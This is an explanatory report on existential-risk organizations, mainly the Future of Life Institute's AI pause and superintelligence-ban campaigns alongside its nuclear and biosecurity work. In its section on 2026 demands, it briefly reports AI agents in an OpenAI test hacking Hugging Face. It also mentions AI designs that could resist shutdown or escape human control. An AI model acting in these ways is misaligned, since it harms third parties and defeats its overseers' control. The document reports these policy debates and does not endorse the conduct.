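# Existential-risk organizations that combine AI pause advocacy with nuclear and biosecurity work

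## Which existential-risk organizations combine AI restraint with nuclear and biosecurity work?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual candidates for both. Many organizations specialize in one of these dangers, but far fewer work on all three, and fewer still also want developers to slow down or stop building the most capable AI systems. The two organizations most often mentioned in this connection are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns, lobbies and gives grants, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge.

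The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered, so it was a global catastrophe and not an existential one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit in Washington, has published remarks by a speaker who reasoned similarly about nuclear terrorism. The speaker thought a terrorist bomb alone would probably not end or even disrupt civilization, but could set off a much larger exchange between states. Organizations seldom keep to this strict definition of existential risk, though. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", and people might recover from a collapse.

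### Four things that "slowing AI" can mean

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training or developing AI systems above a stated level. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It listed precedents in a footnote, several from biology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The request did not cover all AI research or products already on the market, as FLI explained days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), though much of the commentary treated it as broader. More than 1,100 people had signed by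 29 March, according to Kahn (2023) in *Fortune*, and the count later passed 31,000.

A conditional prohibition is a ban with no end date that stays in force until stated conditions, which campaigners call exit conditions, are met. One example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI organized and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) covered on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want no one to develop superintelligence before there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the wording of the preamble quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a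 Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), put the threshold lower, at "most" cognitive tasks.

A conditional prohibition could last forever if the scientists never agree or the public never consents, whereas a six-month pause ends unless someone extends it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, nevertheless denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He is partly right, since aviation authorities also keep an airliner out of passenger service until they have certified it. But they let the manufacturer design and build the aircraft first, and they do not poll the public on whether it should exist.

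Under voluntary pacing, companies slow their own development, alone or by agreement with one another, without being legally bound to do so. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for it. Miotti, writing for his campaign group ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, rejected the idea, arguing that moving more slowly towards superintelligence would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide legal ban would. FLI took a softer line. In *Statement*, its chief executive, Aguirre (2026), welcomed calls for pacing from world leaders at the United Nations and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

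Ordinary regulation lets development continue under rules such as licences, audits, safety standards and liability for damage. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pressed legislators to include general-purpose AI systems in the Act, according to its *Our Position on AI* (2024). In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI draws a comparison with airlines and pharmaceutical companies, which work under safety standards without anyone proposing to abolish flight or medicine.

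FLI backs several of these measures at once. Its 2023 letter called for a pause and, in parallel, for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, and liability. Its 2024 position combines a pause on frontier experiments with a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and end only when set conditions are met. But an organization that wants audits of AI models may not want to halt anything, which matters when sorting organizations into groups.

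### How nuclear war leads to famine, and what biosecurity covers

Nuclear winter is lasting global cooling caused by soot from fires that nuclear weapons ignite. When cities burn, the largest fires can drive soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for years. Temperatures fall, rainfall weakens, frost arrives in the growing season and farmers lose several harvests in a row. Grain stocks would last for months and exporting countries would keep what they had, so many people would starve in countries that had not been hit and had taken no part in the war. According to the *Nuclear Weapons* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), climate models show summers 20°C colder in several core farming regions for several years, with about half of that cooling still present a decade later. Cooling on this scale would take an all-out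 war between the largest nuclear powers. A smaller war would send up less soot, and researchers dispute how much soot burning cities would put into the stratosphere. FLI also cites a 1979 estimate that 28–88% of Americans and 22–50% of Soviet citizens would die in a nuclear war. That estimate includes the effects of blast, radiation and damage to the power grid, but not nuclear winter, which no one had yet worked out.

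Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens, the two routes named in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Measures against deliberate release include the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which outlaws such weapons, and screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what a customer is trying to buy. A virologist has already used DNA ordered online to make the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Biotechnology* page. Measures against accidents include laboratory containment and limits on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. NTI has recently added mirror life to its agenda, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to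 recognize.

Pandemic preparedness covers surveillance such as sewage testing, countermeasures such as vaccines and masks, and plans for outbreaks of any origin. It overlaps with much of biosecurity, but not all of it. A vaccine factory is useful whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, while checking DNA orders doesn't help against natural outbreaks. The Cambridge astrophysicist Martin Rees gave a reason for particular concern about pathogens from laboratories in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). He said that outsiders can detect a nuclear weapons program, but a lone person can create a pathogen, and he worries about how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance.

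FLI uses the term "AI convergence" for risks where AI amplifies nuclear, biological or cyber dangers. For example, a model might help someone design a pathogen, or software in a nuclear command system might give officers less time to question a false alarm.

### How the field formed

The oldest organizations in this field began as responses to the atomic bomb. Scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), and Manhattan Project veterans in Chicago started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same year. Since 1947 the Bulletin has published the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe. The board that sets the clock now has experts on biological threats, disruptive technologies and climate change as well as nuclear risk. The Bulletin is now a multi-cause organization, meaning it has standing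 work on at least two of AI, nuclear and biological risk.

Media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded NTI in 2001 to reduce nuclear danger, and it later built a large biosecurity program. Nelson Mandela founded The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, in 2007.

The founders of CSER and FLI instead began by asking what could wreck or end human civilization, and they considered several technologies together from the outset. Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012, although its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. FLI followed in 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders: Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Volunteers ran FLI at first, coordinated by Krakovna. Tallinn is the only person who co-founded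 both organizations, and he has sat on FLI's board since the beginning.

The groups had other ties. In 2015 CSER helped organize the conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI safety research, and FLI counts that conference among its early achievements. Rees, Tegmark and Daniel Holz all have backgrounds in cosmology. Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, which gets some of its money from FLI, and he chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. He told Physics Today that familiarity with the size and age of the universe may predispose cosmologists to see humanity as fragile.

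Shared founders and funders are no evidence of shared positions, however. FLI now focuses much more on AI than it used to and describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff. CSER is still a university centre that studies biological and environmental risks alongside AI.

### Three tests, and who passes them

An organization belongs to the group in this report's title if it meets three conditions:

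1. The institution itself has taken a public position for AI restraint, meaning a pause or a prohibition. Support for ordinary regulation does not count, and neither does the signature of a staff member or trustee.
2. It has standing nuclear work: a program, a post, a regular publication or sustained advocacy on nuclear weapons, as opposed to one statement.
3. It has standing biological work, by the same measure.

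FLI is the only organization that passes all the tests, though its biological work is limited. The comparison covers six multi-cause organizations and, for contrast, the campaign group PauseAI.

| Organization | Kind of body | Public position for AI restraint | Standing nuclear work | Standing biological work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigner and funder | Yes, for a pause and for a prohibition | Yes | Yes, but thin and now mostly about AI |
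| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University research centre | No known institutional position; at least one researcher signed the 2023 letter | Yes | Yes |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Magazine and keeper of the Doomsday Clock | No known call for a pause or prohibition | Yes | Yes |
| The Elders | Group of former leaders | Wants AI governance; no known call for a pause | Yes, as advocacy | Yes, as advocacy on pandemics |
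| Federation of American Scientists | Science-policy non-profit | No known call for a pause or prohibition | Yes | Yes, with recent work on AI and biology |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Security non-profit | Wants safeguards on AI in biology; no known call for a pause | Yes | Yes |
| PauseAI | Campaign group | Yes | No | No |

The established organizations in these fields do not call for AI restraint. An NTI report on AI and biology makes six recommendations for reducing biological risk "without unduly hindering scientific advances", which is a regulatory aim. In February 2024, The Elders joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in an open letter on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and what they called ungoverned AI. The *FLI Open Letters* page summarizes it as a call for decision-makers to address those risks urgently. Mary Robinson, a former chair of The Elders, went further in October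 2025 by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, but she signed as an individual.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is the easiest organization to mistake for a pause advocate, because it has worked so closely with FLI. Its *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant* (2024) announced FLI funding for an 18-month study of AI alongside nuclear, biological, military and cyber risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a Washington roundtable on AI and biology that the two groups co-hosted on 12 June 2025. They presented the study's final report, *Converging Risks*, at a gala in May 2026, where the FAS's chief scientist stressed that the report was not fatalistic and asked for more government capacity and coordination. Award recipients that evening included the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the superintelligence statement, and Chris Meserole, who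 runs the AI companies' own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, a pairing that a campaign for prohibition would be unlikely to choose.

All six multi-cause organizations work on nuclear weapons, some of them extensively. The FAS runs the Nuclear Information Project, which tracks the world's arsenals using open sources. CSER's researchers have taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders, and its director helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons in May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*. FLI published open letters on nuclear weapons in 2018 and 2022, opposes new warheads and weapons testing, and wants missiles taken off hair-trigger alert.

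The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) record on biological risk is less clear-cut. Its *Our mission* page names nuclear war as a present focus, alongside advanced and militarized AI, and puts "bio-risk" in a second list of topics that FLI also pursues. Biotechnology is still one of its three official focus areas, but the newest posts under that heading are about testing AI models, deepfakes, and AI combined with weapons of mass destruction. The post before those, on gene drives, is from December 2019. CSER has a stronger record on biological risk. It has held workshops on the Biological Weapons Convention and on gene drives, and CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists an assistant professor of health security among its members.

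The result depends somewhat on how strictly one reads "standing". If the biological work had to be recent and independent of AI, FLI would probably not qualify and the group would be empty. Counting calls for regulation as AI restraint would add The Elders, NTI and a large share of everyone who works on AI policy, making the category too broad to be distinctive.

Organizations outside the table tend to work on several existential risks or advocate AI restraint, but not both. Physics Today counts XLab and CSER among only "a handful of centers" that address several existential risks. XLab's students have studied nuclear winter, wastewater surveillance and deception in AI agents, but the laboratory has no known position on a pause. ControlAI and PauseAI make clear demands on AI but have no nuclear or biological program. Both endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as does FLI, so endorsing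 the same AI platform doesn't indicate what other work an organization does.

Calling an organization a "campaigner" requires separate evidence. The word fits FLI, which publishes demands in its own name, lobbies legislators and has paid for advertising. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advise governments, and some have worked inside government agencies, but advising is a normal part of academic work. When the 2023 letter came out, several of them discussed it in the media, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained on the BBC why he had signed, as CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* notes. He signed for himself, not for the centre or the colleagues who gave interviews without signing.

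## What has the Future of Life Institute asked to have paused or banned in AI?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked for a halt to some part of AI development at least five times since 2023, on different terms each time. It first asked for a six-month pause, then for an open-ended ban on superintelligence. By autumn 2026 it also wanted governments to curb recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same research faster. The two September 2026 entries in the table are statements by FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, and its director of policy, Mark Brakel.

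| Demand | Who should act | What should stop | Until when | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not specified | Development of superintelligence | Broad agreement among scientists that it will be safe and stay under control, plus strong public support | 134,015 |
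| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Not specified | Development of superintelligence, and AI designs that can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | Superintelligence: nearly the same two conditions. Designs: no end | 908 people and 313 organizations |
| Aguirre, 24 September 2026 | Every country | Development of the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular | No end stated | FLI alone |
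| Brakel, 28 September 2026 | Governments, by putting pressure on companies | Unrestricted use of recursive self-improvement | Researchers have done the work to make it safe | FLI alone |

### The six-month pause

FLI staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting Stuart Russell, the heads of several AI non-profits, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the field's most cited researchers. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI invited them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, the day Bengio signed according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Someone leaked it before the embargo ended, and FLI tightened its checks after pranksters added false names to the list.

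FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It conceded in the FAQ that the protocols and the new regulation it wanted alongside them would take longer than six months, but defended the pause as a way to channel political will. Laboratories could therefore have resumed training after six months with no protocols in place.

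The threshold was also loose, because there was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested pausing training runs whose total computation exceeded some limit, but it did not name the limit. It said most researchers accept total computation as a good proxy for capability. FLI also wrote in the letter that developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That test is much more demanding, sets no date, and resembles what FLI asked for two and a half years later.

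FLI cited as its precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists had already halted some of these experiments, and at Asilomar they prohibited certain ones and wrote safety rules for the rest. FLI says the pause built trust, which sped up biotechnology later. The comparison makes the letter's case look stronger than it is, because the biologists were mostly academics restraining their own work, whereas the AI laboratories were competing for customers. That week, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, drew on nuclear history instead, recommending the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which Manhattan Project scientists urged restraint over using the atomic bomb on Japan. This precedent is less encouraging because the government used the bomb anyway.

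Most of the early attention went to signatories with technical or business credentials. FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the first signatories. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. Signing was not binding, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### From a date to a condition

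After the letter, FLI turned towards legislation. It published a set of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April 2023. That October it joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in an open letter asking for three American policies under the heading of AI licensing. Its 2024 position paper put both a minimum term and exit conditions on a superintelligence moratorium. In the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 it kept the idea of conditions and dropped the number of years. (FLI's website dates the text to 22 September 2025 and its press release to March 2026, but plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, linked to the live statement on 22 October, the day the press reported it.)

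The 2025 statement's demand is stricter than the 2023 letter's in duration but looser in scope. Any laboratory training a successor to GPT-4 would have had to stop at once under the letter, but under the statement no laboratory has to stop until someone decides that its work counts as developing superintelligence. A company can keep releasing stronger models while denying that its work does. No one has drawn the line between a very capable model and a project to build superintelligence, and the signatories did not propose one.

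They also did not say who would judge the two exit conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of a national academy or a survey of researchers, with any threshold from a bare majority upwards. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament. The gaps make more sense given FLI's aim for the text, which it explained in a preamble that thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. FLI wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A one-sentence declaration can do that, but legislators would have to supply nearly everything else. Aguirre had already written a fuller case in his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

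In a poll FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. According to Hardin, FLI chair Max Tegmark summed this up as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because his 95% includes everyone who didn't endorse the status quo, including people with no opinion and people who would accept rapid progress under some rules.

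The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gave an early count of more than 50,000 signatories. FLI showed 134,015 in September 2026 and the same figure in its November copy of *Our content*, so either people have stopped signing or FLI has stopped updating the total. People could also sign through the petition site Eko, and plex thought that these signatures were added to the total with lighter checks. The fourfold rise in signatories from the 2023 letter therefore reflects how widely FLI and its partners circulated the text more than how many experts changed their minds.

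The 2023 signatories were mainly technologists. The 2025 list added Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Signatories from the nuclear field included Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control at the White House. Wolfsthal wrote that no one should unleash such a system until developers know it cannot escape human control.

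### The pro-human coalition

FLI then tried to turn a list of names into a political movement. It invited about 90 church leaders, union officials, conservative academics, progressive organizers and AI specialists to a hotel in New Orleans and kept the guest list secret until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI's copy is dated 26–28 January 2026, and the coalition announced the declaration on 4 March.

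The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, by FLI's count, although AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gave 34. One of them concerns superintelligence. Its wording is almost the same as that of the 2025 statement, but the signatories of the statement wanted consensus that development "will" be done safely, and the declaration says "can". The declaration's condition is easier to satisfy, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists long before they agreed that competing companies would use it. The change may be accidental.

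Another principle goes further than the earlier texts by barring developers from designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The ban has no condition for lifting it and applies at any level of capability, so it could affect a laboratory's current research and a defence ministry's plans for nuclear command. The declaration also calls for an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. Some of its other prohibitions have little to do with catastrophe, such as those on legal personhood for AI, addictive designs and chatbots that exploit children emotionally.

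Signing does not commit people to all of this, because the copy FLI published specifies that signatories agree "with the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, added a statement supporting that spirit and listing eight priorities of its own, including collective bargaining, copyright and worker training. None of the eight is a pause or a prohibition on superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior Microsoft executive whose job is to build advanced AI, also signed. The 313 organizations that signed have therefore expressed sympathy for a broad agenda, but signing does not mean they are campaigning for a ban.

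FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, leaves out the ban. It began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026). The first advertisement praises the hands that built America and warns that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work. The launch announcement calls for "common-sense safety standards" and quotes a mother who sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, but it does not mention superintelligence, a pause, nuclear weapons or pandemics. In North Carolina, the campaign aimed to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

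There is a good tactical reason to emphasize jobs and children over extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that finding alongside an interview with Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, who said that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Jobs and children bring such people together more easily than extinction does, but FLI can't be sure how many of them would still support it when it calls for a halt to training.

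In February 2026, pollsters commissioned by FLI gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. Respondents preferred keeping humans in charge with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI by 80% to 10%, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) concluded that Americans overwhelmingly support the principles. The poll doesn't settle this, because the first pair leaves out the position of many in the industry, which is fast development with some safety rules, and a voter can favour a prohibition without thinking it important enough to change their vote.

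FLI followed the declaration with a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which drew more than 650 leaders and advocates, according to FLI's *Communications* page. Its newsletter about the event, on 1 October 2026, had the subject line "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?"

### The demands after the summer of 2026

FLI was already concerned about recursive self-improvement when AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In early June, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had warned of the risks of recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing down, and FLI had offered to work with anyone who agreed. After the hack, FLI went from offering cooperation to making demands of governments.

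Aguirre issued his proposals in the week the UN General Assembly opened. Besides the halt on dangerous capabilities, he wanted companies to need a licence before developing a system and another before releasing it. He also wanted liability for AI companies, criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion from national markets of companies that fail basic safety requirements. Market exclusion gives leverage to states that host no leading laboratory. Finland cannot stop a training run in California, but it can refuse to let the company sell in Finland, and if enough states did the same, the company's revenue would fall.

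Four days later, Brakel made a slightly softer request in response to a joint statement by heads of state. He wanted countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement, wording he took from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and he included an exit condition, which Aguirre had not. He opposed shielding the companies from legal liability. He also asked for more money for hardware verification, technology that would let one country check how another is using its AI chips, so that China and the United States could one day trust a deal. Aguirre's list contains no step towards such a deal. The two statements are compatible if Brakel's is the immediate step and Aguirre's is the goal, but a government that wanted to comply would have to ask FLI whether it means a halt or a limit.

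FLI also wants a treaty on weapons that use AI to select and kill people without a human decision. On 28 September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders. Ministers there called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in November. FLI wanted such a treaty long before the pause letter, and its case for one does not depend on claims about superintelligence.

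### Did the 2023 letter mistake hype for danger?

Critics attacked the 2023 letter from the day it came out, as Ars Technica's *Fearing loss of control, AI critics call for 6-month pause* (2023) noted. They complained that FLI had helped AI companies with their marketing by treating GPT-4 as the forerunner of minds that might replace humanity, and that the letter drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from discrimination, disinformation and exploited labour. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru were among the critics, even though their paper on the dangers of large language models comes first in the letter's list of references.

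On hype, FLI replied that AI systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, that no law of nature stops them from becoming more general, and that the stakes justified caution even if FLI was wrong. On present harms, it pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, American risk-management standards and regulatory action against misleading claims about AI, and said that concern for one set of harms does not exclude concern for the other. FLI's wider policy work supports that claim. However, the pause exempted every product already on the market, so it would not have helped people treated unfairly by existing systems unless the regulations FLI also asked for had been adopted.

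By 2026 some critics were making nearly the opposite complaint. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) pointed out that three years had passed, AI had become far more capable, and people were still around. It accused the "doomers" of retreating from extinction to mass unemployment, though unemployment in the United States was 4.3%. FLI did give jobs more emphasis, but its 2025 press release still names human extinction as a possibility. The 2023 letter gave no date for a catastrophe, so three years without one cannot refute it, but they do count against its threshold of GPT-4. Developers trained many stronger systems with no disaster of the kind FLI feared, and a pause at that level would have delayed useful products to prevent a danger that was, at the earliest, several generations away. FLI can answer that no one could have known this in March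 2023, and that the hack of 2026 shows what those later generations can do.

### Would rivals stop?

The other main objection is that a company or country that pauses hands the lead to those who carry on. In 2023 FLI answered that the pause covered only the largest training runs, that it would be too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. The second point no longer held once FLI dropped the time limit. A prohibition that might last for decades gives rivals plenty of time to catch up, so its supporters need an agreement that binds the rivals too.

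Tegmark's more recent argument starts from that problem. In an autumn 2026 interview, which Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* relayed from the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, he compared the race to a Greek tragedy. He said the heads of the leading companies understand the danger but do not trust one another, so none of them can stop alone and the rest of the world has to step in. He thus treats the objection as a reason for government action.

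It works well within one country, where a government can bind all the companies at once. Between countries the same distrust returns, and there is no world government to resolve it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described Anthropic's idea of a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, because well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree. President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI the same week Aguirre made his demands. Brakel's hardware verification is meant to help the parties to a deal detect cheating, but it can't make them want a deal. Some sceptics doubt even the domestic version. One told Scientific American in June 2026 that, leaving China aside, Musk would never slow down. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, joined the calls for voluntary pacing that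 September.

### What the demands have achieved

No laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter, as FLI acknowledged in June 2026. *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, an article in The Conversation, described an industry with no sign of slowing down and a Microsoft executive who reportedly spoke of very high pressure from the top to release new models quickly. According to FLI, UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, used the letter to urge its member states to act faster on AI ethics. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, though FLI claimed only that its letter had added to the momentum.

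Evidence of FLI's later influence is mostly circumstantial. FLI described Anthropic's warning of June 2026 as an echo of its letter, but Anthropic based the warning on the prospect of recursive self-improvement, a concern its own research could have raised without FLI. The laboratories that paused in 2026 did so after their own security incidents. FLI's newsletter reported that summer that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down, which suggests that the idea had become respectable inside the industry, though not necessarily because of FLI.

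The closest match to FLI's demands is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced in the US Congress. It calls for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence until a federal body guarantees that the technology is safe, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), which reported in October on an article by Sanders in *The Atlantic*. The bill combines FLI's 2023 pause with its 2025 conditional ban. Unlike FLI, it specifies who would decide whether to lift the ban, replacing scientific consensus and public consent with the decision of one agency. That is far easier to administer, but a president who wanted the ban lifted could appoint people willing to lift it. Cumming listed Sanders as a supporter of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so he knew FLI's proposals, but this does not establish that they shaped the bill.

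In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, citing warnings from the industry's own engineers and scientists. FLI's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, had reacted to the midterm elections on 5 November with a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning". Congress had passed neither a pause nor a ban by then.

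FLI has had more tangible success with children's safety. In March 2026, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The arrangement does not limit what AI laboratories may train.

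## What nuclear and biosecurity work has the Future of Life Institute done?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) at first treated nuclear weapons as an issue in their own right. It planned a campaign against investment in them, gave prizes to people who had helped avert nuclear war, and paid ten teams of scientists to study how nuclear war would affect the climate and the food supply. It did much less on biological risk, mainly two prizes and some writing for the public. Since 2023, almost all of its new work on nuclear or biological risk has been about how AI could make it worse.

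### A campaign against investing in the bomb

FLI planned a 2016 campaign to persuade universities, local governments and individuals not to invest in the production of new nuclear weapons. It expected to spend about $100,000: half on identifying the companies involved, $45,000 on part-time student organizers and the rest on incidentals. These figures come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to the effective altruism movement, which gave FLI $100,000 for general support and publicly explained its doubts.

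Divestment does little to cut off money for warheads. If a university sells its shares in a missile manufacturer, someone else buys them, and the government still pays for the missiles from its defence budget. The campaign therefore had to work by stigmatizing nuclear weapons enough that politicians would choose to have fewer of them. Open Philanthropy guessed that success in the campaign would be only weakly linked to wider attitudes on nuclear policy. It also suspected that FLI would be less effective outside AI, because other subjects did not necessarily need the attention and credibility that FLI had brought to the risks of AI.

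Open Philanthropy still saw a case for FLI to try nuclear advocacy. It thought the field needed new voices, and FLI knew many prominent academics as well as student groups that might welcome a concrete project. A few small wins could also have prepared FLI for something larger. FLI's biggest nuclear project turned out to be a research grant program rather than a campaign, and it made better use of FLI's contacts among scientists.

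### The Future of Life Awards

In 2017 FLI began giving an award to people who had made the world much safer but received little recognition at the time. Each winner receives $50,000, which Tallinn pays, and anyone whose nominee wins gets $3,000. The winners and reasons below come from FLI's *Future of Life Award*.

| Year | Winners | Reason | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Preventing a nuclear strike during the Cuban Missile Crisis | Nuclear |
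| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Overriding a Soviet early-warning system | Nuclear |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Biological |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Helping to eradicate smallpox | Biological |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer | Environment |
| 2022 | Jeannie Peterson, Paul Crutzen, John Birks, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Alan Robock | Developing and popularizing the science of nuclear winter | Nuclear |
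| 2023 | Nicholas Meyer, Edward Hume, Brandon Stoddard, Walter F. Parkes, Lawrence Lasker | Making two Cold War films that reduced the threat of nuclear war | Nuclear |
| 2024 | James H. Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety | AI |

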